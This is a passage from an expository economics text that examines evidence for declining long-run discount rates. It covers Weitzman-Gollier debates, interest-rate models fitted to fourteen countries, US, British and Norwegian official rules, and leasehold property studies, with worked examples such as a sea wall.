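In *Checking the Evidence for Declining Discount Rates* (2020), the independent researcher Szabolcs Szekeres rejects all of these estimates, arguing that Weitzman's method rests on a fallacy and that the empirical studies repeat it. To test this, Szekeres simulated interest rates with a model fitted to three-month Treasury bill rates from 1992 to 2017. The correctly calculated rate did not decline for investors who don't mind risk. For risk-averse investors, it could decline if the project's risks interacted with those of their other investments, but otherwise it was only slightly lower and showed no lasting fall.

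Szekeres (2026), in *Social Discount Rate Dilemmas in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, sets out the supposed fallacy in full. The textbook present value of $1 is the sum that will grow to $1 at the market rate. If the rate is uncertain, Szekeres says, it should be the sum that will grow to $1 on average:

$$\text{Present value} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j e^{r_j t}}$$

Weitzman averages the discount factors $e^{-r_j t}$ instead. Averaging the inverses of several numbers gives a different result from inverting their average, so the two methods disagree whenever rates are uncertain and persistent. Szekeres's formula gives a discount rate that rises with the horizon.

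The algebra is right, and it leads to the same reversal as in the Weitzman-Gollier puzzle. The dispute is over what a present value should measure. In the earlier example, where the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% for a century, Szekeres's formula values $1 million due in 100 years at $1,819 today. Investing $1,819 yields $1 million on average, but that is the average of about $2 million at 7% and $4,945 at 1%. If the rate turned out to be 1%, someone who had promised $1 million of flood repairs could pay for almost none of them.

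Freeman and colleagues defended averaging discount factors in 2015, before Szekeres's later papers. They treat a future benefit that is certain as a riskless bond with a single payment, and price it one year at a time. Suppose a bond pays $1,000 in two years, this year's rate is 4%, and next year's will be 1% or 7%. A year from now the bond will be worth $961.22 on average. Discounting that at 4% gives a price of $923.53 today, the same as averaging the discount factors. Szekeres's formula gives $922.70. A buyer at that price could expect to gain 4.17% in the first year, more than the 4.08% on one-year bills, so traders who don't mind risk would bid the price up to $923.53.

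This reply is good but incomplete. At $923.53, someone who wanted only the largest average sum after two years would do better to put the money in one-year bills and reinvest it, which would yield $1,000.90 on average. Each price suits people who care about money at a different date, so choosing between them depends on how much good an extra dollar does in each case. Szekeres (2015), in *When should the distant future not be discounted at increasing discount rates?*, acknowledges that Gollier and Weitzman are widely thought to have solved the puzzle this way. The 2020 simulation doesn't overturn their solution, because persistent swings in interest rates are what make discount rates decline, and twenty-five years of Treasury bill rates can't reveal swings that last for decades.

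Szekeres's practical proposal is more useful than the charge of fallacy. Under the proposal, a project owes the market rate on its capital until its benefits have repaid that capital. Any later benefits are discounted at a separate rate of social time preference, which Szekeres accepts a government may let decline, or set to zero, on ethical grounds. Most projects pay back within a few decades, so market rates a century ahead rarely matter to them. But a sea wall that costs $100,000 and prevents no damage for 100 years has no earlier benefits to repay its capital. At 4%, the capital cost grows to about $5.5 million over that time, far more than the $1 million of damage the wall prevents. Whether the wall is worth building therefore depends entirely on the market rate for the whole century.

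### From estimates to official rules

The American rules drew on Newell and Pizer directly. Pizer presented the research in January 2007 in a talk hosted by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which stated that it had not reviewed or approved the contents. By 2010 the agency's guidelines included a rate of 2.5% for projects that affect later generations, based on the average of the two models. A federal working group on the cost of carbon used the same 2.5% as the lowest of its three rates.

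A constant 2.5% rate gives a carbon value of $15.1, while weighting Newell and Pizer's two published estimates equally gives $8.50. The main reason for the gap is that the working group started the models at 3% instead of 4%. A constant rate also discounts the first decades less than a schedule that starts high and falls. Officials who adopted 2.5% as a summary of this research therefore got a higher carbon value than any of the declining schedules in the table produces.

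The general American rule is Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analyzing regulations. The 2003 version set discount rates of 3% and 7% and allowed an additional test at a lower rate when a regulation affected later generations. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2%, chiefly because real Treasury yields had fallen over the previous three decades, and added lower rates for the distant future. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one. His order of January 20 had already disbanded the working group on the cost of carbon and withdrawn its estimates.

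Britain's rule is in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. Its 2003 edition introduced a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, which falls to 3% until year 75, 2.5% until year 125, 2% until year 200, 1.5% until year 300 and 1% after that. The 3.5% comes from the Ramsey formula, and the rate falls over time because the future is uncertain. According to Freeman and colleagues, the market-based estimates influenced British policy indirectly. In June 2025 the Treasury published a review of the Green Book and announced a separate, independent review of the discount rate.

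Norway gives a market-based reason for lowering its discount rate over time. According to its 2012 guidelines, quoted by Freeman and colleagues, nobody can lock in a market rate beyond 40 years, and interest-rate risk grows with the horizon. The guidelines recommended 3% for years 40 to 75 and 2% after that. The finance ministry adopted these rates, with 4% for the first 40 years, and kept them in its 2021 instructions.

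The table compares the three countries' rules for $1 million of benefits, with yearly compounding.

| Rule | Value if due in 100 years | Value if due in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 circular at 7% | $1,150 | $1 |
| United States, 2003 circular at 3% | $52,000 | $2,700 |
| United States, 2023 circular at its basic 2% | $138,000 | $19,100 |
| Britain, 2003 schedule | $50,800 | $6,200 |
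| Norway, 2021 instructions | $45,100 | $6,200 |

Under the declining schedules of Britain and Norway, a benefit 100 years away is worth no more than under a constant 3% rate, because both schedules start above 3%. They don't give future benefits a higher value than the constant rate does until the second century. None of these rules includes a negative rate, and the lowest rate in the British schedule, 1%, applies only after 300 years.

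## A model in which real rates can fall below zero

Real interest rates were below zero for 19% of the American record and 56% of the Chilean one, but many standard interest-rate models don't allow negative rates. Masoliver and colleagues therefore chose a model in which the real rate fluctuates around an average and has no lower limit. The model gives a simple formula for the discount rate at very distant dates. That rate depends heavily on how long low rates last, which is hard to measure.

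### Why the usual models don't fit

The five researchers compared three models from finance. The log-normal model, like Newell and Pizer's simulations, keeps the rate above zero. In the Feller model, which economists call the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model, shocks shrink as the rate approaches zero, and a pull toward the average raises it again.

Both models suit nominal rates better than real ones, which have no floor because inflation has no upper limit. To fit either model to real rates, a researcher would have to delete or alter the years with negative rates, which raise the value of distant benefits the most.

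The third model, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck, allows negative rates. The physicists George Uhlenbeck and Leonard Ornstein devised it in 1930 to describe the random motion of particles, and Oldrich Vasicek applied it to interest rates in 1977.

### Average, volatility and speed of return

In this model, the real rate r changes over a short time dt by

$$dr = -\alpha (r - m)\,dt + k\,dw$$

- m is the average to which the rate tends to return.
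- α (alpha) is the speed of return. Its inverse, 1/α, measures persistence in years.
- k is the volatility, the size of the random shocks.
- dw is a normally distributed random shock, independent of all earlier ones.

For the United States, Farmer and colleagues estimated an average real rate of 2.6%, a volatility of 1.8% and a persistence of 5.6 years. If today's rate is one percentage point above average, the model predicts it will be 0.84 points above after one year and half a point above after about four years.

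Over a long period, the rate has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $k/\sqrt{2\alpha}$, or 3.0% for the United States. Under this distribution, the rate is below zero 19% of the time, as it is in the data.

### Deriving the long-run rate

The discount factor depends on the accumulated rate, which is the sum of the yearly rates from now until the benefit arrives. A shock that raises the rate by one point today also raises it, by less and less, in later years. These effects add up to 1/α points, or 5.6 points in the American case. The long-run rate then follows in four steps:

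1. The accumulated rate after t years is mt on average.
2. A year's shocks eventually move the accumulated rate by about k/α. Shocks in different years are independent, so their variances add up to about $(k^2/\alpha^2)t$ when t is much longer than 1/α.
3. A sum of normally distributed shocks is also normally distributed. If X is normal with mean M and variance V, the average of $e^{-X}$ is $e^{-M + V/2}$.
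4. The discount factor is therefore roughly $e^{-(m - k^2/2\alpha^2)t}$, which gives the long-run rate:

$$r_\infty = m - \frac{k^2}{2\alpha^2}$$

In the American case, k/α is 10.1%. Half its square is 0.5 percentage points, so the long-run rate is 2.1% instead of 2.6%.

Farmer and colleagues got the same formula by a longer route that also gives the exact discount factor at every date. If the rate starts at its average, their result implies a forward rate for year t of

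$$f(t) = m - \frac{k^2}{2\alpha^2}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\right)^2$$

For the United States, the discount rate falls to 2.25% after ten years and 2.1% after thirty. At these rates, $1 million due in 100 years is worth $118,000 today, compared with $74,000 at a constant 2.6%.

In 2014 Farmer and colleagues believed they were the first to derive the long-run rate for this model. *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (2018) applies the same mathematics to the growth term in the Ramsey formula and notes that the result corresponds to Vasicek's original one. The formula was therefore already familiar in bond pricing, and Farmer's group contributed by applying it to long records of real rates.

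### Persistence can do it alone

The reduction $k^2/2\alpha^2$ equals the variance of the rate multiplied by its persistence in years. The long-run rate therefore depends on persistence as well as on the average and spread of past rates. The rows of the table differ only in persistence. They all use the American average of 2.6% and standard deviation of 3.0%, so the rate is negative 19% of the time in each.

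| Persistence | Long-run rate | Value today of $1 million due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | $81,000 |
| 5.6 years (the American estimate) | 2.1% | $118,000 |
| 17 years | 1.1% | $235,000 |
| 30 years | -0.1% | $352,000 |
| 50 years | -1.9% | $418,000 |

Spain is the clearest actual example. Its average rate, 5.7%, was the highest of the fourteen countries. Its volatility was 2.9%, not far above Sweden's 2.5%, but its estimated persistence was 17 years. That makes k/α about 49%, which puts the long-run rate about 12 percentage points below the average, at -6.4%. With the American persistence of 5.6 years and nothing else changed, Spain's long-run rate would be 4.4%.

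Spain's discount factor rises above 1 after about 43 years, and $1 million due in a century is worth roughly $27 million today. Spain's rate takes much longer than 30 years to reach its long-run value, although Farmer and colleagues write that every country's rate does so within that time. Their formula gives Spain a forward rate of only -2.6% at year 30. Their claim is true of the United States.

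### A long-run rate below almost every observed rate

The long-run rate can even be lower than the rate in almost every year. With an average of 3%, a standard deviation of 1% and a persistence of 500 years, the long-run rate is -2%, although the rate is negative in only about one year in 740 and below -2% in only about one year in 3.5 million.

This happens because, on a few paths, low rates last so long that the discount factor becomes very large, and those paths eventually outweigh all the others. In this extreme example, this takes many centuries, and the equivalent rate over the first 100 years is still 2.9%. Therefore, for a sea wall or a climate policy, the discount factor at the relevant date matters more than the long-run rate.

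The same reasoning shows how far to trust each country's result. Half of the American present value at 100 years comes from paths on which the real rate averages less than 1.7% over the century. The model gives these paths about a one-in-six chance, so the result depends on fairly ordinary futures.

Half of the Spanish present value comes from paths on which the real rate averages below -12% for a century. The model gives such paths a probability of about 1 in 90,000, and nothing in two centuries of Spanish data resembles them. When Farmer and colleagues split the Spanish record into four equal parts, the lowest average was -0.5%. The $27 million figure therefore depends heavily on the far tail of a normal distribution, where the data cannot check the model.

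### Two fits to the same records

The group fitted the model to the fourteen countries twice. In the first fit, in 2013 and 2014, they set m to the average of the series. They estimated α from how the correlation between rates faded as the gap between dates grew, then calculated k from the standard deviation. Nine countries had positive long-run rates, which averaged 2.1%, while their real rates averaged 2.7%.

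In the second fit, Perelló and colleagues used maximum likelihood, choosing the values of m, α and k that make the observed steps from one record to the next most probable. With this fit, only four countries still had positive long-run rates.

| Country | Records | Persistence, first fit | Long-run rate, first fit | Persistence, second fit | Long-run rate, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | yearly | 7.1 years | 2.4% | 6 years | 5.7% |
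| United Kingdom | yearly | 5.3 years | 2.8% | 6 years | 2.8% |
| United States | yearly | 5.6 years | 2.1% | 17 years | 1.8% |
| Sweden | yearly | 4.0 years | 1.9% | 15 years | 0.95% |
| Denmark | quarterly | 4.3 years | 2.7% | 62 years | -2.0% |
| Canada | quarterly | 3.8 years | 2.5% | 70 years | -4.2% |
| South Africa | quarterly | 4.8 years | 1.1% | 65 years | -6.5% |
| Australia | quarterly | 5.3 years | 1.9% | 112 years | -10.3% |
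| Argentina | quarterly | 2.6 years | 1.1% | 44 years | -18% |
| Spain | quarterly | 17 years | -6.4% | 60 years | -36% |
| Italy | quarterly | 4.5 years | -5.4% | 179 years | -178% |
| Japan | quarterly | 4.2 years | -10% | 189 years | -243% |
| Chile | quarterly | 2.5 years | -26% | 50 years | -392% |
| Germany | quarterly | 5.0 years | -160% | 141 years | -4,094% |

Both fits use the same underlying interest rates and prices. In most countries the main change is in persistence, which rose from a few years to half a century or more. In Spain the estimated volatility fell by almost half, to 1.5%, but persistence rose from 17 to 60 years, which outweighed the fall in volatility.

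Masoliver, Montero and colleagues (2022) compare the two fits in *Valuing the Future and Discounting in Random Environments*, a review of their own work. They attribute the lower rates to the smaller values of α, and interpret the effect in turbulent countries as a sign that the model's parameters were not constant.

How often the data were recorded may be another cause. In the table, the four countries with positive long-run rates in the second fit are exactly the four with yearly records. The researchers averaged inflation over ten years, so two neighboring quarters share 39 of their 40 quarters of inflation, and the real rate hardly moves between them. Using only neighboring records then makes it look as if the rate hardly ever returns to its average. The first fit also used longer gaps, which makes it less sensitive to this problem.

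For a perfectly smooth series, using quarterly instead of yearly records would make the estimated reduction four times too large. Dividing the reductions by four in the ten countries with quarterly records would raise the rate to 2.6% for Denmark, 1.0% for Canada, and about 0.4% for Australia and South Africa. The rates for Argentina and Spain would stay negative, at about -2% and -4%. These figures are rough because four is the upper limit for this distortion. Still, they suggest that much of the difference between the fits comes from how often the data were recorded.

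The Dutch result looks wrong for a different reason. The average Dutch rate is 6.0% in the second fit but 3.2% in the first, which used the same data. With almost two centuries of data and a persistence of only six years, the two methods should give nearly the same average. The other three positive rates average 1.9%.

### How large the errors are

Perelló and colleagues report a standard error of 1.2 percentage points for the American long-run rate and 7.3 points for the Spanish one. These nearly match the errors for the average rate m, so they appear to leave out the uncertainty about α. Because the reduction depends on 1/α², a 10% error in α changes it by about 20%.

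Including the published error in α raises the standard error to about 1.7 percentage points for the United States and about 70 for Spain. The Danish long-run rate becomes -2%, give or take 10 points, so the change of sign between the two fits means little. Britain's error is only about 0.7 points because its record is long and its persistence is short.

These calculations also assume that the model is right. In their later study of Britain and the United States, Farmer and colleagues say the work on other countries has "minor statistical reliability" because data were scarce.

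### Do the parameters stay the same?

The model assumes that m, k and α never change. To test this, Farmer and colleagues divided each country's record into four equal parts and estimated the long-run rate for each, using the value of α estimated from the whole record.

| Country | Lowest of the four estimates | Highest of the four estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| United Kingdom | 0.6% | 4.0% |
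| United States | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Canada | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Sweden | -0.3% | 3.8% |
| Netherlands | -0.4% | 5.0% |
| Australia | -1.1% | 4.8% |
| South Africa | -2.3% | 5.1% |
| Argentina | -4.4% | 6.5% |
| Spain | -4.8% | 4.5% |
| Italy | -20% | 5.5% |
| Japan | -23% | 3.9% |
| Chile | -74% | 10% |

Germany is not in the table because of its hyperinflation. Only Denmark, Britain and the United States had positive long-run rates in all four parts, and every country had a positive rate in at least one. The differences between parts were more than ten times the standard errors, which the researchers took as a strong sign that the parameters change over time.

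Across the American range, the present value of $1 million due in 100 years falls from about $740,000 at 0.3% to $22,000 at 3.8%. An estimate of 2.1% for the whole record does not remove that uncertainty.

In Spain, the long-run rate for the whole record (-6.4%) is lower than the rate for any of the four parts. This is possible because the average real rate varied widely between parts, from -0.5% to 13.5%. When the model is fitted to the whole record with a single average, it treats these differences as very long fluctuations, which raises both the variance and the estimated persistence.

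But the model treats a lasting change in the average rate as a fluctuation. If Spanish rates were once high because lenders feared default, and later fell because the debt became safer, the model would project huge future swings from that one-time change. The long decline in real rates since the Middle Ages causes a milder form of this problem elsewhere. Rogoff and his co-authors avoided it by measuring departures from a falling trend, and generally found that these departures faded sooner.

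### Rare bursts of inflation

A normal distribution fits calm countries much better than turbulent ones. The model implies that real rates are below zero 14% of the time in Britain and 25% of the time in Spain, exactly as in the data. It overstates the share for Germany (58%, compared with an actual 14%), Italy (51%, compared with 28%) and Japan (56%, compared with 33%).

The error arises because a normal distribution is symmetrical. Germany had many years of ordinary real rates and one hyperinflation, which made them deeply negative. Accounting for the hyperinflation requires a standard deviation of 54%, so the model also implies German real rates above 40% about a sixth of the time.

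Milder versions of the problem appear in Britain and the United States. The later study by Farmer and colleagues found that three-month real rates had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Their simulated three-month rates were negative 43% of the time in Britain and 42% in the United States, compared with 32% in the data for both. The simulated ten-year rates came closer, at 34% and 26% compared with 38% and 30% in the data, but only after the researchers added random noise to match the actual spread.

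They suspect that allowing for extreme values would lower the long-run rate further. Masoliver, Montero Torralbo and Perelló (2021) found theoretical support for this in *Jump-diffusion models for valuing the future*. When they added jumps of random size to the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, to represent events such as pandemics and global wars, they found that the jumps may drastically reduce the discount rate.

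If the probability of very large losses falls off too slowly, the average discount factor becomes infinite and the model can't be used to value anything. The model avoids this by assuming a normal distribution, so its finite answers for turbulent countries depend on the assumption that fits those countries worst.

### Three other models for American rates

Perelló and colleagues also tried three alternatives on the American data and called the results "basically unchanged". The numbers give a less reassuring picture.

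The first alternative is a Feller model with its floor lowered from zero to -4.15%, the lowest American real rate on record. Its long-run rate was about 3.4%, compared with 1.8% in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model. The two rates are compatible given their errors, but $1 million due in a century is worth about $33,000 today at 3.4% and $165,000 at 1.8%. Much of the gap arises because the shifted model puts the average real rate at about 4.5%, well above the 2.6% in the data.

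The second alternative is a log-normal model with the same lowered floor, -4.15%. Shocks multiply the distance between the rate and the floor, and with the estimated parameters this distance tends to shrink over time. The long-run rate is therefore -4.15%, and the discount factor eventually grows by 4.15% a year. The paper describes the discount factor as approaching a constant, but this is true only of the part that comes from the rate's distance above the floor. The parameters are so uncertain that the data are also consistent with a positive long-run rate of up to 4% or 5%.

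In the third alternative, the average m drifts slowly and returns to a fixed level, which answers part of the objection about changing parameters. Perelló and colleagues report that the American long-run rate is practically zero if the average returns twenty times more slowly than the rate does. The average would then have a persistence of about 330 years, which is longer than the American record, so the data can't confirm or reject it. The figure is also rough because the published formula, with a constant average, gives only half the reduction of the basic model.

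Across these models, the American long-run rate ranges from about -4% to above 3%. In every model, it is below the average rate, but this follows from averaging discount factors and holds for any model with lasting uncertainty. It doesn't show that we know how large the reduction is.

### Keeping only the positive countries

Masoliver and colleagues decline to use discount factors that grow with time, and say they don't mean to imply that such factors are realistic for the five countries with negative results. They note in passing that all five have had fascist governments. Their estimate of about 2% comes from the other nine countries.

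The second fit shows how selecting countries by their results biases the average upward. Long-run rates fell in most countries, yet the average of the positive rates rose from 2.1% to 2.8%, mainly because the countries with low rates had dropped out and the doubtful Dutch figure had more weight.

Other ways of summarizing the first fit give somewhat different answers:

| Countries included | Long-run rate |
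|---|---|
| Positive in all four parts of the record (three countries) | 2.5% average |
| Positive over the whole record (nine countries) | 2.1% average |
| The same nine and Spain | 1.2% average |
| All fourteen | 1.5% median |

Adding Spain is a reasonable test because it is the only excluded country with a positive average rate. The median of all fourteen countries is also useful, since no single hyperinflation can dominate it. Both figures are close to Stern's 1.4%. But the median does not correct for errors in persistence, and in the second fit it is about -8%.

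The 2% figure is best understood as the rate for a country that stays stable, and nobody can guarantee that a country will do so for a century. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the rate will be 2.1% for the next century and a 5% chance that savers will lose 1% a year throughout. Averaging the discount factors gives an equivalent rate of 1.4%. Leaving out the risk of instability thus biases the estimate upward, which works against the researchers' own case for a low rate. However, the historical data can't establish whether 5% is the right chance.

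### A check with short-term rates

The reduction for Britain and the United States holds up better than the other results. In their later study, Farmer and colleagues estimated the model from three-month Treasury bills, without averaging inflation over ten years. They also used simulations to correct their estimate of α, which had been more than 10% too high because they had only one observation a year.

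Persistence was much shorter than in the ten-year data, at 1.2 years in Britain and 1.5 in the United States, and volatility was much higher, at 8.9% and 5.8%. These differences largely cancel, so the reduction is about 0.6 percentage points in Britain and 0.4 in the United States, compared with about 0.5 in both countries in the first fit. The two fits should roughly agree because averaging inflation over ten years spreads each shock out without changing its total effect on the accumulated rate.

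The two series differ far more in their averages. Real rates averaged 3.3% in Britain and 2.6% in the United States in the ten-year series, but only about 0.8% in both countries in the three-month series. Subtracting the reductions from the three-month averages leaves a long-run rate of about 0.3% for Britain and 0.4% for the United States, before any allowance for the price of risk. In these two countries, the choice between ten-year and three-month rates affects the long-run rate several times as much as uncertainty about future interest rates does.

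## Which market return to use

Perelló and colleagues acknowledge that the fits to fourteen countries treat investors as indifferent to risk. Most investors want extra return for holding a long bond, because its price falls when interest rates rise. A model that leaves this out will tend to put distant rates too low. Government debt is also only one of many investments, and over the past 150 years average real returns have ranged from about 1% a year on short-term government bills to 7% or 8% on shares and housing.

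### Adding a price for risk

Farmer and colleagues dealt with the first problem in their study of Britain and the United States, which they circulated in 2017 and published in 2024. They added the price of risk, written q, which is the extra return investors demand for each unit of interest-rate risk they bear. The formula for the long-run rate gains one term:

$$r_\infty = m + \frac{qk}{\alpha} - \frac{k^2}{2\alpha^2}$$

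The ratio k/α measures how much the price of a very long bond moves in a typical year. For Britain it is about 10.9%, and the estimated price of risk is 0.13, so investors want about 1.4 percentage points of extra return (0.13 × 10.9).

The researchers inferred q from the gap between short and long rates. Three-month Treasury bills carry almost no interest-rate risk, so they used bills to estimate m, k and α. They then chose the q that makes the model's ten-year rate match the average ten-year rate in the data. From 1900 to 2002, British real rates averaged 0.98% on three-month bills and 1.63% on ten-year bonds. The American averages from 1919 to 2002 were 0.96% and 2.00%. (These dates come from the study's histograms, and they support the earlier inference that its high shares of negative years describe the 20th century alone.)

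| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average short-term real rate, after correcting for bias | 0.84% | 0.83% |
| Added for risk | 1.41 points | 1.78 points |
| Subtracted for fluctuations | 0.59 points | 0.40 points |
| Long-run rate, as published | 1.69% | 2.21% |
| Range from 5th to 95th percentile | 0.76% to 2.63% | 1.35% to 3.07% |
| Value today of $1 million due in 100 years | $185,000 | $110,000 |

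The British parts add up to 1.66% because the published parameters are rounded.

In both countries the long-run rate is higher than the average short rate. Fluctuations lower it, as Weitzman's argument predicts, but the reward for risk raises it by more. Without the effect of fluctuations, the long-run rates would be about 2.3% and 2.6%, still far below the 4% or more that Nordhaus used. The long-run rates are therefore low mainly because average rates are low. The extra weight that averaging gives to negative years contributes much less, though those years also pull down the average itself.

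### A result close to the ten-year average

The long-run rates are also close to the average ten-year rates, 1.63% and 2.00%, because the method requires q to reproduce the ten-year average. Going from ten years to the very distant future therefore adds only about 0.1 points in Britain and 0.2 in the United States. If the British fluctuation term were twice as large, q would have to be higher to match the same average, and the long-run rate would fall by less than 0.1 points.

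The choice of years matters much more. British ten-year real rates averaged 3.3% in the series that starts in 1694, and the same method would turn that average into a long-run rate of roughly 3.5%. The change of years explains why the British estimate fell from 2.8% in the first fit to 1.7% here, even though the new study added a term that raises it. The first fit also used ten-year yields as if they were short rates, so it already included some reward for risk. The 1.7% figure is probably the better guide if currencies stay off the gold standard, but it rests on a single century with two world wars and the inflation of the 1970s.

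The published ranges are too narrow, as Farmer and colleagues accept, because they were calculated as if the model were correct. The British price of risk could be zero, since its range runs from -0.04 to 0.34. British ten-year real rates were below three-month rates about half the time, so the reward for holding long bonds is an average with many exceptions.

Two further problems affect the estimate of q in opposite directions. The study assumes that lenders forecast inflation correctly. If the inflation of the 1970s surprised them, holders of ten-year bonds lost more than holders of bills, who could soon reinvest at higher rates. Bondholders would then have expected a larger extra return than they got, and the true long-run rate would be higher than the estimate. On the other hand, part of the extra return on ordinary bonds compensates holders for inflation risk. A sea wall prevents real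 damage whatever happens to prices, so its discount rate shouldn't include that part.

The researchers conclude that the historical data support Stern's 1.4% and don't seem to support the higher rates of Nordhaus. The first conclusion is reasonable, because Stern's rate is well inside the British range and just inside the American one. The second is weaker, because Nordhaus's rate is an estimate of the return on capital in general, which is riskier than government debt. Evidence about bonds can only show that his rate is too high for benefits as safe as a bond.

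### What buyers pay for rents a century away

Bonds rarely run beyond 30 years, but some property contracts run for centuries. In England and Wales, and in Singapore, a buyer can own a flat forever as a freehold or for a fixed term, such as 99 or 999 years, as a leasehold. When a lease ends, the flat goes back to the freeholder. The price gap between a freehold and a 100-year lease on an identical flat is what buyers pay today for all the rent from year 100 onward.

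Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, used this to estimate how households value distant income. They compared almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013, controlling for location, date, size, age and other features. They did the same for about 380,000 private property sales in Singapore. If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a constant rate r, a lease with T years left should sell for less than the freehold by the fraction

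$$e^{-(r-g)T}$$

The table gives their results for England and Wales. The last column applies the formula at the middle of each range.

| Years left on the lease | Discount compared with a freehold | Implied rate minus rent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% | 2.0% |
| 100–124 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 125–149 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 150–300 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 700 or more | about 0% | too small to measure |

Housing returned at least 6.5% a year by their estimates, and rents grew by about 0.7%. At those rates, all rent after year 100 would be worth 0.3% of the freehold price, or £1,500 on a £500,000 flat. Buyers paid 10% to 15% of the freehold price for it, or £50,000 to £75,000. Those prices fit a discount rate of 1.9% net of rent growth, and adding rent growth gives a discount rate of about 2.6%.

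To test whether flats with shorter leases are worse flats, Giglio and colleagues compared rents in about 29,000 London listings. They found no systematic difference between flats on short leases, long leases and freeholds. Leases with more than 700 years left sold for the same price as freeholds, so buyers didn't seem to dislike leases as such. When Giglio and colleagues controlled for the original length of the lease, the discount for leases with 80 to 99 years left fell only from 16% to 13%.

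That last check has not held up, so the 2.6% is much less certain than it was. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British analysis with public records for the same years and places. They found the same basic relation between lease length and price, but it disappeared when they controlled for the original lease term or compared flats within the same building. Some of the discount may reflect the kinds of building that have shorter leases. The controls may also be so strict that they leave too little variation to detect a real effect.

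Other property studies give higher rates. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) used historical sales, many from before leaseholders gained the right to extend in 1993. It found a rate at 100 years of around 3% after subtracting rent growth, compared with 1.9% in the original study. *Dynamics of the long-term housing yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2026) used thousands of leases that owners had extended by 90 years or more, so it could compare the same flat before and after. It estimates a long-term housing yield, roughly the discount rate minus expected rent growth, of about 5% until the 2008 financial crisis and 2.7% in 2024. With rent growth of 0.7%, these results imply discount rates between about 3.4% and 5.7%.

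Even on the original figures, 2.6% is the rate on everything a property yields from year 100 onward, and much of that arrives far later. Giglio and colleagues also fitted an illustrative schedule of discount rates, which starts above 13% and falls with the horizon, to both the lease discounts and the high average return on housing. Their formula gives an equivalent constant rate of 4.0% for a single rent payment due in exactly 100 years, and 3.0% for one due in 200 years. A sea wall that prevents one flood in 2126 is more like the single payment than the endless stream.

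### Safe and risky returns

Rents and profits are both risky. *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) reports returns on the main asset types in 16 advanced economies. *Long-Term Real Rates of Return*, on niepelt.ch, lists the averages from the working paper version, and the last column below uses each average as a discount rate.

| Asset | Average real return per year | Value today of $1 million due in 100 years |
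|---|---|---|
| Short-term government bills | 1% | $368,000 |
| Government bonds | 2.5% | $82,000 |
| Shares | 7% | $912 |
| Housing | 8% | $335 |

Another version of the abstract, quoted by Equitable Growth, puts the returns on both shares and housing at about 7%. The 1% return on bills is close to the British and American averages in the study by Farmer and colleagues, so those two countries were not unusual.

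The bottom rows overstate the return a fund could rely on. A volatile asset grows more slowly than its average yearly return suggests. For example, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% averages zero but leaves only 75% of the money. More importantly, someone who puts $912 into shares can't be sure of having $1 million in a century. The fund and the sea wall are comparable only if they are about equally likely to deliver when people need the money.

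In finance theory, the right discount rate depends on whether a project pays off when people are rich or poor, because an extra dollar does more good when they are poor. Suppose the safe rate is 2%, and in 100 years people are equally likely to be rich or poor. An extra dollar does twice as much good if they are poor. The three projects below each pay $1 million on average.

| Project | Pays if people are poor | Pays if people are rich | Value today | Equivalent rate |
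|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | $1 million | $1 million | $135,000 | 2.0% |
| Pays only in the rich future | nothing | $2 million | $90,000 | 2.4% |
| Pays only in the poor future | $2 million | nothing | $180,000 | 1.7% |

If a dollar does ten times as much good in the poor future, the last two rates become 3.7% and 1.4%. Uncertainty about a project's payoff therefore doesn't by itself justify a higher discount rate. A fire insurance policy has a very uncertain payoff, yet people accept a negative average return on it because it pays out when they have lost their house.

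Economists disagree about which row describes climate policy. In Nordhaus's DICE model, climate damage acts like a tax on output, so it is largest when the economy has done well. Preventing it then brings the largest benefits in rich futures, and those benefits should be discounted at a rate above the safe rate. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) argue in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* that climate change is instead a rare disaster that makes people poor. Preventing it is then a form of insurance, and the discount rate should be below the safe rate at every horizon.

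They use property to put a ceiling on that rate. House prices tend to fall in financial crises and wars, so housing is a risky asset and its discount rate should exceed the safe one. If the discount rate for housing rents more than 100 years away is 2.6%, the safe rate at that horizon must be lower, and the rate for climate insurance lower still. The logic is sound, but the ceiling depends on the lease estimate. The rates implied by the other property studies would put it above 3%, and perhaps above 4%.

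The model of Giglio and colleagues also reverses the usual schedule, in which discount rates fall with the horizon, as Farmer and colleagues and the British Treasury have argued they should. Insurance is most valuable against the damage just after a disaster, before the economy adapts, so the model's discount rate for climate policy starts well below the safe rate and rises with the horizon. The two approaches differ little for benefits a century away, since both give about 2%, but they differ a great deal for the first 30 years, when the British rate is 3.5% and Giglio and colleagues would go below their 1% to 2% estimate of the safe rate.

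For an ordinary sea wall, a rate somewhat above the safe one seems right, because the wall protects buildings that will be more numerous and more valuable if the economy grows. The case for a lower rate is stronger for projects that prevent famine or the collapse of a region, whose benefits go to people who have become poor.

### Why government bonds pay so little

Government bonds may yield less than investors would require from other equally safe investments. An owner can sell a Treasury bond within minutes, even in a crisis, or use it as collateral for a loan, so investors accept less interest on it. Rules that force banks and pension funds to hold government debt lower the yield further.

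A sea wall offers none of these advantages, since nobody can sell it in a panic or borrow against it. Its discount rate should therefore exclude the reduction in yield that investors accept for convenience. If convenience lowers a bond's yield from 2.5% to 2%, the right rate for an equally safe but unsellable benefit is 2.5%. Over 100 years, the extra half point lowers the present value of $1 million from $135,000 to $82,000.

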